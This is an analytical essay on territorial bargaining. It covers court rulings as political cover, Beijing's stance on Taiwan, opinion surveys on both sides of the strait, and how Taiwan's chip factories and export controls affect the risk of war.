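A leader who would accept a compromise may fear that voters will punish whoever signs it. A court ruling can protect the leader, who can then say that the judges, not the government, gave the land away. In the earlier example of leaders who stir up public feeling, A's public demanded at least 0.6 of a territory and B's demanded at least 0.5, so no deal was possible. If a ruling made each public willing to accept 0.1 less, any division that gave A between 0.5 and 0.6 would satisfy both.

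Justwan and Fisher (2017), in *International Adjudication and Public Opinion in Territorial Disputes*, tested this with 494 Indian respondents recruited online. They imagined that Britain had handed three small, uninhabited islands in the Bay of Bengal to India five years earlier, and that China or Pakistan now demanded all three. Some read that India's government had decided to give up two islands to end the dispute. Others read that it had done so after an international court ruled that it must.

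The ruling made the concession more popular. With controls for personal background and views of the neighbour, it multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer by about 3.0 for China and 2.6 for Pakistan. If 30 percent of a public would approve of a concession their government made on its own, effects of this size would raise approval to between 53 and 56 percent. Respondents were also more likely to consider a compromise fair.

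The ruling did not make respondents less afraid that the neighbour would demand more land later. This fits the survey in Japan, where a promise of international monitoring did not make a deal more acceptable. Courts seem to help more with a leader's embarrassment than with the commitment problem. Even the emotional benefits were uneven, since the ruling reduced the anger respondents expected to feel about a concession to Pakistan but not about one to China. If anything, respondents found the concession more humiliating for the country when a court had ordered it.

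The experiment probably overstates what a court could do in a hard case. The version without a court gave no reason for surrendering two of the three islands, so almost any respectable reason might have helped. The islands were also imaginary and had been Indian for only five years. The results give no evidence that a ruling would reconcile absolutists to losing Jerusalem or Kashmir, and they might despise the court instead.

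Approval of a court also depends on who sits on it and what it is asked to do. Li argues that people in a superpower see an international court as less legitimate when a judge from a rival power casts the deciding vote against their country. In *Analyzing Mass Attitudes Toward the International Court of Justice*, Justwan, Fisher and colleagues (2021) argue that support for taking a dispute to court and support for obeying a costly ruling have different psychological sources. A government could therefore go to court with public approval and lose that approval if the ruling went against it.

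The International Court of Justice has no police, so it relies on states to carry out its rulings. It also generally cannot hear a case unless both states have consented. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, lets parties send a dispute to the court only if all those involved agree. In 2002 the court awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, although Nigerian forces held much of it and most of its inhabitants considered themselves Nigerian. Nigeria objected at first, but it withdrew its troops in 2006 after UN-backed negotiations and completed the handover in 2008. A government that agrees to a case and then defies the ruling damages its reputation and makes its other promises harder to believe. That risk, together with several years of diplomacy, was enough to get Nigeria to comply.

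A ruling is better than a lottery in one way, because it gives the loser reasons, but a loser strong enough to keep the land can still reject it. As the surveys in China and Japan suggested, a state that already controls the land it claims has little to gain from a trial.

### When do these arrangements last?

The cases are few, and scholars know them partly because they were striking successes or failures. They can therefore suggest, but not prove, the conditions under which a dispute can be managed without dividing the stake. The cases differ most clearly in whether one side can gain by waiting. In Antarctica, no state strengthens its claim by building or patrolling. Around the Senkaku islands and in the territories that Israel occupied, the side that held the land could use the delay to strengthen its position, which gave the other side a reason to end the delay.

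An arrangement also works better if governments can tell when someone has broken it. In Antarctica, observers can inspect stations for weapons. China and Japan had no text that settled whether buying an island from its owner was a breach. Even with a written agreement, a government can interpret the text as it likes, as with the 2014 statement, or leave it unfinished, as with the gas agreement.

The prospect of material gain also affects whether a dispute can be managed. Interest in the Senkaku islands grew after a survey found signs of oil. The Antarctic parties addressed this problem with a 1991 protocol that banned mining. Their remaining disagreements are about krill and marine reserves, where the 1959 treaty offers the least protection.

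The balance of power may be the hardest condition to control. Deng proposed leaving the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands dispute to a wiser generation, but in the decades that followed China built a far larger coast guard. As China grew stronger, it had less reason to accept Japanese control, even if its view of who owned the islands never changed. China's growing power puts the same pressure on the vague wording about Taiwan in the US–China communiqués and the 1992 Consensus.

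## Is unification with Taiwan a sacred stake for the Chinese Communist Party?

Taiwan has about 23 million people and its own government and army, and the Chinese Communist Party has never ruled it. In 1949 the Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang (KMT), lost China's civil war and moved the government of the Republic of China to the island, while the Communists founded the People's Republic on the mainland. Each government claimed to represent all of China. Taiwan has since become a democracy, and the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which holds the presidency, considers it already independent, but Beijing considers it part of China. If the Communist Party holds unification sacred, no benefit would persuade it to renounce the goal, although it might still agree to wait.

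### What the Party's texts commit it to

The preamble of the 1982 state constitution calls Taiwan part of China's "sacred territory" and unification the duty of all Chinese people, including those in Taiwan. The word "sacred" proves little by itself, because Article 12 of the same constitution calls socialist public property "sacred and inviolable", yet the government sold or closed tens of thousands of state firms from the 1990s on.

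The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if a major event occurs that would lead to secession, or if no possibility of peaceful unification remains. The leadership decides whether any of these conditions has been met, and the law sets no deadline.

The Party has been more flexible about what unification would involve. Under "one country, two systems", the formula it later applied to Hong Kong, Taiwan would keep its own economic and social system. In white papers in 1993 and 2000, Beijing promised not to station troops or officials on the island, but it left that promise out of the 2022 white paper. Even so, the Party has offered to bargain over who would exercise many of the powers of government, but it has refused to trade away the principle that Taiwan belongs to China. Iran similarly gave up centrifuges in 2015 but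 kept its claim to a right to enrich uranium.

Party leaders connect Taiwan to their right to rule through the idea of national rejuvenation. In the official history, foreign powers humiliated China for a century after the First Opium War began in 1839, and the Communists ended this in 1949. Japan took Taiwan in 1895, so the island's separation is a part of the humiliation that the Party has yet to reverse. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012, wants rejuvenation complete by the middle of the century, and the 2022 white paper presents unification as indispensable to it. Together, these statements come close to setting a mid-century deadline for unification, though no leader has publicly set a date.

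The link between unification and the Party's purpose gives leaders a stronger reason never to renounce Taiwan than to recover it quickly. Renouncing the island would contradict the Party's account of its own purpose, but leaders who have not yet recovered it can say they are still working toward unification.

Xi's latest major statement fits this pattern. On 12 November 2026, the 160th anniversary of the birth of the revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, he called resolving the Taiwan question an "unwavering historical mission" of the Party. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says Taiwan ‘reunification’ must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026) reports that he promised to pursue unification peacefully and did not mention force, which China has never renounced. The same day, Taiwan's defence ministry detected 29 Chinese military aircraft on a "joint combat readiness patrol" around the island. A spokesman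 for Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, said Xi's wording differed little from past statements.

### Taiwan before 1943

The Party did not always claim Taiwan. In 1936 Mao Zedong told the American journalist Edgar Snow that China had to recover its lost territories, including Manchuria. But he said the Communists would help the people of Korea and Taiwan, both then Japanese colonies, if they wanted independence from Japan. In a 1979 article on the Party's statements between 1928 and 1943, Frank Hsiao and Lawrence Sullivan found that the Party had treated the Taiwanese as a distinct people and supported their independence. Its position changed around the time of the Cairo Declaration of 1943, in which the American, British and Chinese leaders said Japan must return Taiwan to the Republic of China.

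A weak revolutionary movement had good reason to encourage any revolt against Japan, and Taiwan's independence from Japan need not have meant permanent separation from China. But Mao did not propose independence for Manchuria, which Japan also controlled, so the Party did not simply inherit an ancient belief that Taiwan was inseparable from China. A goal can still become sacred within a few decades, as nuclear energy apparently did for some Iranians.

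The Party has not treated all the territory it claims alike. The political scientist Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving the People's Republic since 1949 and found that China had offered compromises in 17 of them, often accepting less than half of the disputed land. In its settlement with Tajikistan, it received about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed. Fravel classifies the disputes over Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as homeland disputes, and China never offered to give up sovereignty in any of them.

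General nationalism therefore can't explain the refusal to compromise over Taiwan. Material interest might explain it, since most of the land China conceded was remote and thinly populated, and Fravel argues that Beijing often gave it up to win its neighbours' help against unrest inside China. Taiwan is rich and lies across the sea routes to China's main ports, so even a government with no attachment to Taiwan would have wanted more in return for giving it up.

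### What Chinese citizens accept

*Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan* (Liu and Li 2023) reports a survey from late 2020 and early 2021 that asked Chinese internet users about five policies. Respondents judged each separately, so they could accept several.

| Policy towards Taiwan | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Full-scale war to take the island | 55% |
| Limited military campaigns on its outskirts | 58% |
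| Economic sanctions | 57% |
| Keeping the status quo and building up strength until unification | 55% |
| Separate governments, with unification not necessarily the outcome | 22% |

Although 55 percent of respondents accepted war, only 1 percent accepted it and rejected every other option, so nearly everyone who would support an invasion would also support a milder option. *Solving the Taiwan Issue* (Lee 2023) reports that people were less willing to support coercion if they expected heavy economic losses, many casualties, strong Taiwanese resistance or American intervention.

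The last row is the most relevant to sacredness. The Bangkok Post reports that 71 percent rejected an outcome without unification. But Liu and Li did not ask respondents whether any benefit could change their minds, and some of the 71 percent may have preferred unification without holding it sacred, so the share who held it sacred was probably below 71 percent in this sample. The sample came from an opt-in panel and was better educated than the country as a whole.

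*Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu 2026) reports a later survey by the Carter Center and Emory University, which asked 2,506 adults more directly about force between October 2025 and January 2026. Thirty-eight percent agreed that China should not use force to unify with Taiwan under any circumstances, and somewhat more disagreed. If Taiwan formally declared independence, 81 percent would support limited operations against its offshore islands, but only 32 percent would support a full-scale attack. Half thought force would only make the Taiwan issue worse, twice as many as disagreed.

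Respondents' reasons for valuing Taiwan were mostly historical. Eighty percent said unification would resolve a long-standing historical issue and 71 percent mentioned a shared culture, compared with 45 percent who considered Taiwan's chip industry important. These answers resemble those of the Japanese respondents who became less willing to share an island once they read that it had belonged to Japan. The Party teaches similar reasons, so the answers can't show how attached people would be to Taiwan without that teaching.

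The trend is unclear. In an earlier survey by the same institutions, 55 percent opposed force under any circumstances, according to The Star's *Most mainland Chinese citizens oppose use of force to unify with Taiwan* (2025). Opposition was 51 percent in a pilot survey in the summer of 2025, then dropped to 38 percent. But The Diplomat (2025) describes a separate annual survey in which support for a military solution was declining. Events abroad also affect public opinion. In experiments in June 2022 and June 2023, Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had modestly raised Chinese support for using force against Taiwan, while information about Western military aid to Ukraine weakened that effect.

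Fear may distort all of these figures. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* compares direct questions with list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Some people see a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If they agree with an average of 2.6 statements and the others with 2.0, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive one, but nobody has to admit it. Support for the Party was above 90 percent when researchers asked directly and between 50 and 70 percent in the list experiments.

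It is hard to tell in which direction the fear would bias answers about Taiwan. Someone who wants to sound patriotic may exaggerate their support for war, while someone who wants to follow official policy may say they favour peaceful unification. The direction is clearer for permanent separation, which is close to a political taboo. Liu and Li avoided the word "independence" for this reason, and they think the true share who would accept separation may be higher than 22 percent.

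Public opinion may also have little influence on the decision. The political scientist Sung Wen-Ti told the Bangkok Post that policy on Taiwan depends mainly on Xi and the Party's core leadership. Amanda Hsiao of the International Crisis Group thought that strong nationalism could limit Beijing's options, but that officials could calm public feeling if they wanted more freedom to act. If she is right, the public constrains the Party less than it would an elected government, and we can infer less from the public's attachment to Taiwan about what the leaders would accept.

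### Decades of waiting

Party leaders have often said that unification can wait. In 1973 Mao told Henry Kissinger that China could do without Taiwan for the time being and let it come "after one hundred years". At the end of that decade, Beijing established diplomatic relations with the United States even though Washington planned to keep selling weapons to Taiwan. This is about as close as the Party has come to making a concession on Taiwan in exchange for other benefits, and it conceded only a delay in unification while keeping its claim to the island.

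Military weakness can explain much of this patience. China shelled islands held by the KMT in the 1950s and fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, but for most of the period it could not realistically have invaded the main island against American opposition. It would have had to wait whether or not it considered unification sacred.

Waiting can also be the better choice for a government that thinks it could win a war. Suppose the Party values unification at 1 and permanent separation at 0. A war would succeed with probability 0.6 and do harm equal to 0.3 on the same scale, so its expected value is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Ignoring any harm from delay, the Party should wait as long as it sees more than a 30 percent chance of eventual peaceful unification. If a declaration of independence cut that chance to almost nothing, the Party would fight. This matches the Anti-Secession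 Law, which tolerates indefinite delay but not a formal break.

If the Party cares twice as much about unification, the same losses from war equal only 0.15 of the stake's value, and war is worth 0.45. The Party still waits, but only while it thinks the chance of peaceful unification is above 45 percent. A strongly attached Party can therefore be patient, though a smaller drop in its estimate of that chance would end its patience. The decades of waiting show that the Party can postpone unification, but not that it would ever trade away the claim.

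The danger here comes from falling confidence as well as growing military strength. In 2013 Xi said the political division could not be passed down from generation to generation. *Recent Chinese Views on the Taiwan Issue* (Swaine, 2021) found that the foundations of Beijing's policy had not changed fundamentally under Xi. But a growing number of Chinese commentators without official authority believed that peaceful unification would probably require some non-violent coercion.

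### What people in Taiwan want

Opinion in Taiwan gives Beijing reason for pessimism about unification. *Taiwanese / Chinese Identity* (2026), from National Chengchi University's Election Study Center, tracks how people in Taiwan have described themselves since 1992, when 17.6 percent said they were only Taiwanese. In the first half of 2026, 63.1 percent said so, while 30.7 percent said they were both Taiwanese and Chinese and 2.5 percent said they were only Chinese. The only-Taiwanese share has been roughly level since 2020, when it peaked at 64.3 percent (Taipei Times, 2024).

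Identifying as Taiwanese does not necessarily mean wanting formal independence. In the same centre's 2026 figures, 34.4 percent wanted to keep the status quo forever and 25.5 percent wanted to keep it and decide later. A poll reported by Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) asked people what they would want from political talks with Beijing. Over ten years, 44 percent chose the status quo, 43 percent wanted Beijing to recognise Taiwan as a country, and 3.2 percent wanted unification.

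"One country, two systems", Beijing's formula for unification, is very unpopular in Taiwan. In a Mainland Affairs Council poll published on 17 November 2026, 83.2 percent opposed it and 86.2 percent said that Taiwan's 23 million people should decide its future, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026). The council is part of Taiwan's government and has an interest in that result, but SETN reported similar results from a private poll in September, in which 75.7 percent could not accept the formula and 12.1 percent could. Even among KMT supporters in that poll, more people rejected the formula than accepted it.

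Some of this resistance may be absolute. A pro-independence commentary published by Yam News (2026) cites a poll by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, in which 58.7 percent said they would resist a Chinese invasion at any cost, even without American help. But people willing to resist an invasion might still accept a negotiated settlement. Many people who want independence would support it only if it did not cause a war, and support for unification rises somewhat when pollsters describe a China that has become socially, economically and politically similar to Taiwan. These answers depend on the consequences and the terms, which is unusual for people who hold an absolute position.

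Majorities on both sides can therefore accept the status quo for now. But the status quo that Liu and Li offered Chinese respondents would last only until unification, while a third of Taiwanese want it to last forever.

### Have economic offers helped?

Beijing has tried to make unification attractive by offering Taiwan favourable trade terms. *When Identities Clash* (Powers and Lin 2019) describes a 2010 framework agreement under which China cut tariffs on 539 kinds of Taiwanese goods and Taiwan cut them on 267 kinds of Chinese goods. A report commissioned by Taiwan's government estimated that the agreement would raise national income by about 1.7 percent and create roughly 260,000 jobs. In a 2013 services agreement, China promised to open 80 sectors and Taiwan 64.

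The services agreement never took effect. In March 2014 students occupied Taiwan's legislature in the Sunflower Movement. Many protesters feared that trade would make Taiwan too dependent on China to resist unification later. One scholar said at the time that the agreement "wouldn't be a problem" if Taiwan had negotiated it with another state. The KMT lost the presidency in 2016.

Fear of dependence could also explain this apparent backfire effect. People may like the money and take no offense at the offer, but expect China to exploit the leverage that comes with it. That fear was not unreasonable. China withdrew tariff cuts on 134 Taiwanese products in June 2024, weeks after Lai Ching-te of the DPP became president.

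In Powers and Lin's explanation, the problem is closer to insult. Chinese leaders present trade concessions as generosity within one family, but many Taiwanese see the two sides as equals. In their March 2019 survey of 1,810 people, those who saw China as an equal were less willing to cooperate with it than those who saw it as part of the same community. The difference remained after they accounted for national identity and party. The survey could not show which attitude caused the other.

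The best test of whether concessions work is an experiment from April 2022. In *Is China-Taiwan Rapprochement Possible?*, Pan, Kastner and Pearson asked 2,905 Taiwanese adults to judge five hypothetical peace agreements each. Every agreement randomly combined up to four concessions from each side.

| Concession | Change in support for the agreement |
|---|---|
| Taiwan recognises that both sides belong to one China | −12 points |
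| Taiwan renounces independence | −10 points |
| Taiwan buys fewer American weapons | −5 points |
| Taiwan admits more Chinese investment | No significant effect |
| China promises to pursue unification without force | +5 points |
| China supports Taiwan's participation in international bodies | +4 points |
| China stops flights around Taiwan and reduces missiles | +3 points |
| China accepts more Taiwanese exports | No significant effect |

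Money neither raised nor lowered support on average. Only 40.5 percent supported a deal in which Taiwan accepted one China in return for more exports. Support rose to 52.6 percent for a deal in which Taiwan renounced independence and China accepted more exports, renounced force and reduced its military presence. These results match the 2007 experiments in one respect, which is that a concession on principle or safety raised support more than money did. Threats that China would attack if Taiwan refused to sign did not significantly raise support either.

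An average effect of zero could still hide a backfire effect. If a quarter of people became 9 points less supportive when they saw a trade benefit and the rest became 3 points more supportive, the changes would cancel out. The researchers did not identify absolutists in advance, so their results can't rule this out. About a third of respondents rejected even the deal in which China made every concession and Taiwan made none. They may have been absolutists or thought that Beijing would break its word.

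Pan and colleagues emphasise commitment problems on both sides. A Taiwanese government that accepted one China could lose the next election to a party that didn't. Taiwanese who remember how Beijing treated Hong Kong have reason to doubt a promise of autonomy. An agreement could also make Washington less willing to help Taiwan, which would let China demand more. These problems would obstruct a deal even if nobody considered the stake sacred.

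### Two formulas for one China

Governments have kept the dispute manageable with wording that avoids the question of who owns Taiwan. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. It said it did not challenge that position, but it did not endorse it either. In the communiqué of 1979, Washington recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China but again only acknowledged the Chinese position on Taiwan. The Chinese text translated "acknowledges" as *chengren*, which often means "recognises", so Beijing could read more into the sentence than Washington did.

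In a third communiqué, in 1982, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. President Reagan privately linked the reduction to China's peaceful conduct and assured Taiwan that he had not agreed to consult Beijing about the sales. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress had passed in 1979, commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons but does not commit it to fight for Taiwan.

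The texts remain official policy, but recent presidents have made statements in tension with them. Joe Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan. Donald Trump, by contrast, called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip" after a summit with Xi in 2026. Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, notes that this contradicted the policy of not discussing such sales with Beijing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that policy had not changed. Zeller and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the State Department was holding back an arms package worth more than $11 billion before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi.

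The 1992 Consensus served a similar purpose between Beijing and Taipei. It refers to talks between semi-official representatives of the two sides in 1992, although a KMT politician coined the name only in 2000. In the KMT's version, there is one China but the two sides interpret it differently, so "China" can mean the Republic of China. Beijing stresses the one China and says little about the different interpretations. The DPP denies that the talks produced any consensus.

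The formula worked while both governments wanted to use it. President Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT endorsed it after 2008, and the two sides signed 23 agreements during his eight years in office. Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP succeeded him in 2016 and did not endorse it, and Beijing suspended official contact. In January 2019 Xi reaffirmed the Consensus in the same speech that proposed a Taiwan version of "one country, two systems". This made the KMT's looser reading harder to defend in Taiwan. Tsai replied that Taiwan had never accepted the Consensus.

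The 1992 Consensus survives mainly as a condition for talking to Beijing. In April 2026 the KMT's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, became the first leader of Taiwan's opposition in more than a decade to meet Xi in Beijing. *'Reunification will be achieved'* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi reaffirmed the Consensus in his November speech. Beijing refuses to speak to President Lai, whom it calls a separatist.

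Taiwanese resistance to the one-China principle may have softened. In a May 2026 poll of 1,068 people, 58 percent of those who favoured political talks could not accept the principle as a precondition, compared with 72 to 77 percent in four surveys from 2019 to 2023. Kelly Yang, who helped oversee the poll, attributes the change to doubts about American support under Trump, and found that people's answers were unrelated to their national identity. If she is right about the cause, some Taiwanese became more flexible because their alternative to a deal got worse, as bargaining theory would predict. But only the 61.6 percent who favoured talks were asked the question, so at most about a quarter of the whole sample said they would accept the principle.

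### Relations in late 2026

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the United States must do "the right thing" over Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence". Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to the Chinese account relayed in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The United States has long used this wording. Beijing would prefer Washington to say that it opposes independence, which would leave less room for a settlement that Taiwan's people chose for themselves.

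On 28 November the DPP won 10 of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties in local elections, twice as many as it held before. The KMT won 11, including Taipei, where it defeated a DPP candidate Beijing had imposed sanctions on. RUSI's *Taiwan's Local Election is Bad News for Beijing* interprets the results as a challenge to China's efforts to stop Taiwan from drifting towards permanent separation. But *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (Wu, 2026) reports that the campaign focused more on local concerns, so the results are weak evidence of opinion on unification.

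Beijing responded the next day that "reunification" could not be stopped, according to The Straits Times' *China responds to Taiwan local elections with new call for ‘reunification’* (2026). A political scientist in Taipei told Wu that the results would unite the DPP behind Lai if he sought a second term in 2028. If Lai wins and neither side changes its conditions for talks, the two governments could remain without official dialogue until 2032.

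## Do Taiwan's chip factories make a deal easier or harder?

Factories in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI systems need, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Other governments therefore have a stake in the island beyond who governs it. Chip supply is much easier to divide than sovereignty, because a company can sell its chips, ration them, license its designs or build a factory elsewhere. But the two stakes are linked, because whoever governs the island also has power over the factories.

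### Who depends on the factories

Most of these chips come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips that other companies design. Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its biggest customers are American designers such as Nvidia and Apple. TSMC reported revenue of $40.2 billion for the quarter in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), with 66 percent coming from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips.

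TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on the same call that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips, build the capacity and reach high volume. A newcomer would probably need longer. Copying an existing generation abroad is quicker but still takes years. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. It expects the second to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. That factory will make 3-nanometre chips, which TSMC has made in Taiwan since late 2022.

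TSMC is also expanding faster at home than overseas. The October report lists 13 new factories in Taiwan over the next few years, including plants that package finished chips, and five or six abroad. About 70 percent of the new sites will be in Taiwan, though this count doesn't account for their size.

### A shield or a prize?

The silicon shield is the idea that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips and a war would stop the factories. The rival view is that the factories make Taiwan more valuable to conquer. In the earlier example, the Party had a 60 percent chance of winning and war did harm worth 0.3, so war was worth 0.30 to the Party. It therefore waited as long as it saw more than a 30 percent chance of peaceful unification.

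Now suppose that working factories would raise the value of unification from 1 to 1.2, and that the factories would still work if China unified with Taiwan peacefully. These numbers are also hypothetical.

| What a war would do | Value of war to the Party | The Party waits if it sees a chance of peaceful unification above |
|---|---|---|
| China captures working factories | 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.42 | 35% |
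| The factories stop, and China loses chips worth 0.1 | 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.20 | 17% |
| The factories stop, but export controls had already cut China off | 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.30 | 25% |
| As in the row above, and China gains 0.1 from its rivals' loss | 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.40 | 33% |

The prize argument is that the factories increase the value of winning. This raises the threshold only from 30 to 35 percent, because peaceful unification would also bring the factories. The shield argument, that the factories increase the losses from war, has a larger effect in this example, but only if a war really would stop them from operating.

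*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that the network of suppliers behind TSMC deters a Chinese invasion more than the factories do. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, on design software from the United States and elsewhere, and on specialty chemicals from Japan. Foreign governments could cut off all of these. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a reason to invade, since it could seize the factories and run them, just as Imperial Japan could seize Indonesian oil fields and use the oil.

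In 2021 the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded. The threat is hard to believe, because Taiwan's people would need the factories even more after losing a war. If Pham and Scholten are right, it is also unnecessary. But a factory that had stopped could still be worth something to China, since it would contain equipment to study and its engineers might be within reach.

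*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) examines whether international crises escalated, using a method that looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. It finds that complex supply chains promote peace on the whole and warns that bringing production home could harm it. But states that share such chains also tend to be rich and to have other reasons to avoid war. The semiconductor case illustrates the theory but does not test it, because China has not attacked Taiwan and nobody knows what it would have done without the chips.

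The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent War?* accepts that chips give China more to lose by using force, but argues that Beijing's interest in eventual unification outweighs this, so a formal declaration of independence would almost certainly bring an attack. The example gives the same result. If the chance of peaceful unification fell to zero, the Party would still prefer a war worth 0.20. Losing the chips would have to lower the war's value by 0.3, three times the assumed amount, before the Party no longer gained by fighting.

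Chips are also only part of the economic damage, because a war would disrupt shipping through the Taiwan Strait whatever happened to the factories. Verschuur, Lumma and Hall (2025), in *Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints*, estimate that hazards of all kinds disrupt an average of $192 billion of trade a year at the world's narrow sea passages. If the prospect of sanctions and closed sea lanes did not deter Beijing, the prospect of losing chips as well might not either.

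### Who would suffer most?

Taiwan's chip factories make war less likely, but they don't necessarily help Taiwan in a negotiation. Suppose the stake is China's degree of control over the island, from 0 to 1. China would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would lose China 0.3 and its opponents 0.2. The bargaining range then runs from 0.3 to 0.8. If stopping the factories adds 0.1 to China's losses and 0.2 to its opponents', the range widens to run from 0.2 to 1.0, and most of the new settlements favour China. At the top of the range, conceding everything would be no worse for China's opponents than fighting.

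Taiwan and the United States may well have more to lose than China, because American companies buy most of TSMC's advanced chips. In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, Liu (2026) treats the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan as a source of both vulnerability and influence. Goldstein (2026) names the danger for Washington in the title of an opinion article, *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*.

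China can also put pressure on the factories without a war. Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers need, and the Stimson Center notes that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. The factories kept producing chips, so losing these exports was less decisive than losing access to ASML's machines would be. Distant events can also disrupt supplies. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers also need, until the war with Iran halted its production.

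### What export controls change

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines and expert help needed to make them (Collins and Erickson 2023, *Silicon Hegemon*). Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list in June 2025. The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls since 2022. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. According to Pham and Scholten, the summit between Trump and Xi in May 2026 produced no concrete framework for export controls.

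Critics argue that the controls weaken the shield, because China cannot lose chips it already cannot buy. In the table, this raises the value of war from 0.20 to 0.30. If China also gained from its rivals' loss, for example because American AI companies ran short of chips, war would be worth 0.40 and the factories would encourage an attack.

The strength of this argument depends on how much China still buys. TSMC earned about 11 percent of its revenue from customers in China in 2024, and Chinese manufacturers use Taiwanese chips in ordinary products such as phones and cars. The controls therefore removed only part of the chip supply that China would lose in a war, and partial sales of AI chips restore some of it.

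Controls may also affect when a government would fight. According to the political scientist Dale Copeland, trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. A government that expects its access to shrink may decide to fight before it becomes weaker. The declining state in the two-round example attacked for the same reason, and this reasoning would apply to China if the controls were making it fall steadily behind in AI.

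China's own chipmaking complicates this prediction. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, which SMIC had made without ASML's most advanced machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of such a machine. The prototype had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for doing so was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If the Chinese government expects to catch up, it has a reason to wait. But China would need Taiwan's chips less with each year of progress, so a war would harm it less.

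According to foreign commentary relayed by the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026), China needs only enough chips of its own to get through a war and the years after it, even if it never matches TSMC. Progress in domestic chipmaking could therefore make an attack less urgent now, but also reduce the damage China would suffer if it attacked later.

### Factories in Arizona

Partly because of American pressure, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona in July 2026, which brought the total to $265 billion. According to *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?* (Lomberg 2025), the Trump administration demanded in September 2025 that Taiwan move half of its chip production to the United States or risk losing American military protection. The administration also wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's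 term, although Taiwanese officials called a shift of that size impossible.

People in Taiwan fear that Washington will care less about the island once the United States can make its own chips. Suppose that China's chance of winning a war is 40 percent if the United States intervenes and 80 percent if it does not. If the chance of intervention is 50 percent, China's overall chance of winning is 60 percent. If moving chip production to the United States cut the chance of intervention to 25 percent, the balance of power would shift and China's overall chance would rise to 70 percent, even if no one built new weapons. Leaving aside the factories themselves, the value of war to the Party would rise from 0.30 to 0.40.

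The size of this effect depends on how much chips drive American policy. Washington evidently had other reasons to care about Taiwan, since the Taiwan Relations Act is eight years older than TSMC, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was still a small company. The Stimson Center says joint investment in AI may tie American interests more closely to Taiwan's. It also reports that Washington's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. It says only one of six planned Arizona factories was operating in May 2026, so any effect of relocation on American interest will be gradual.

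A slow loss of American interest in Taiwan should make China more patient, because Taiwan's bargaining position would weaken and China could expect better terms each year without fighting. The argument for haste is that chip production is also leaving Taiwan, but this argument holds only if China could run the factories it seized. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese government-backed think tank, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, and complained that the company was moving production to the United States.

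Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that Taiwan's indispensable role in chipmaking drives other countries to rely on it less. The title refers to the American Civil War, when the Confederacy expected Britain to intervene because it needed Southern cotton. Britain used its stocks, bought more cotton from India and Egypt, and stayed out. Chips are harder to replace than cotton, but buyers have far longer to prepare.

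### Trade terms that one side can change

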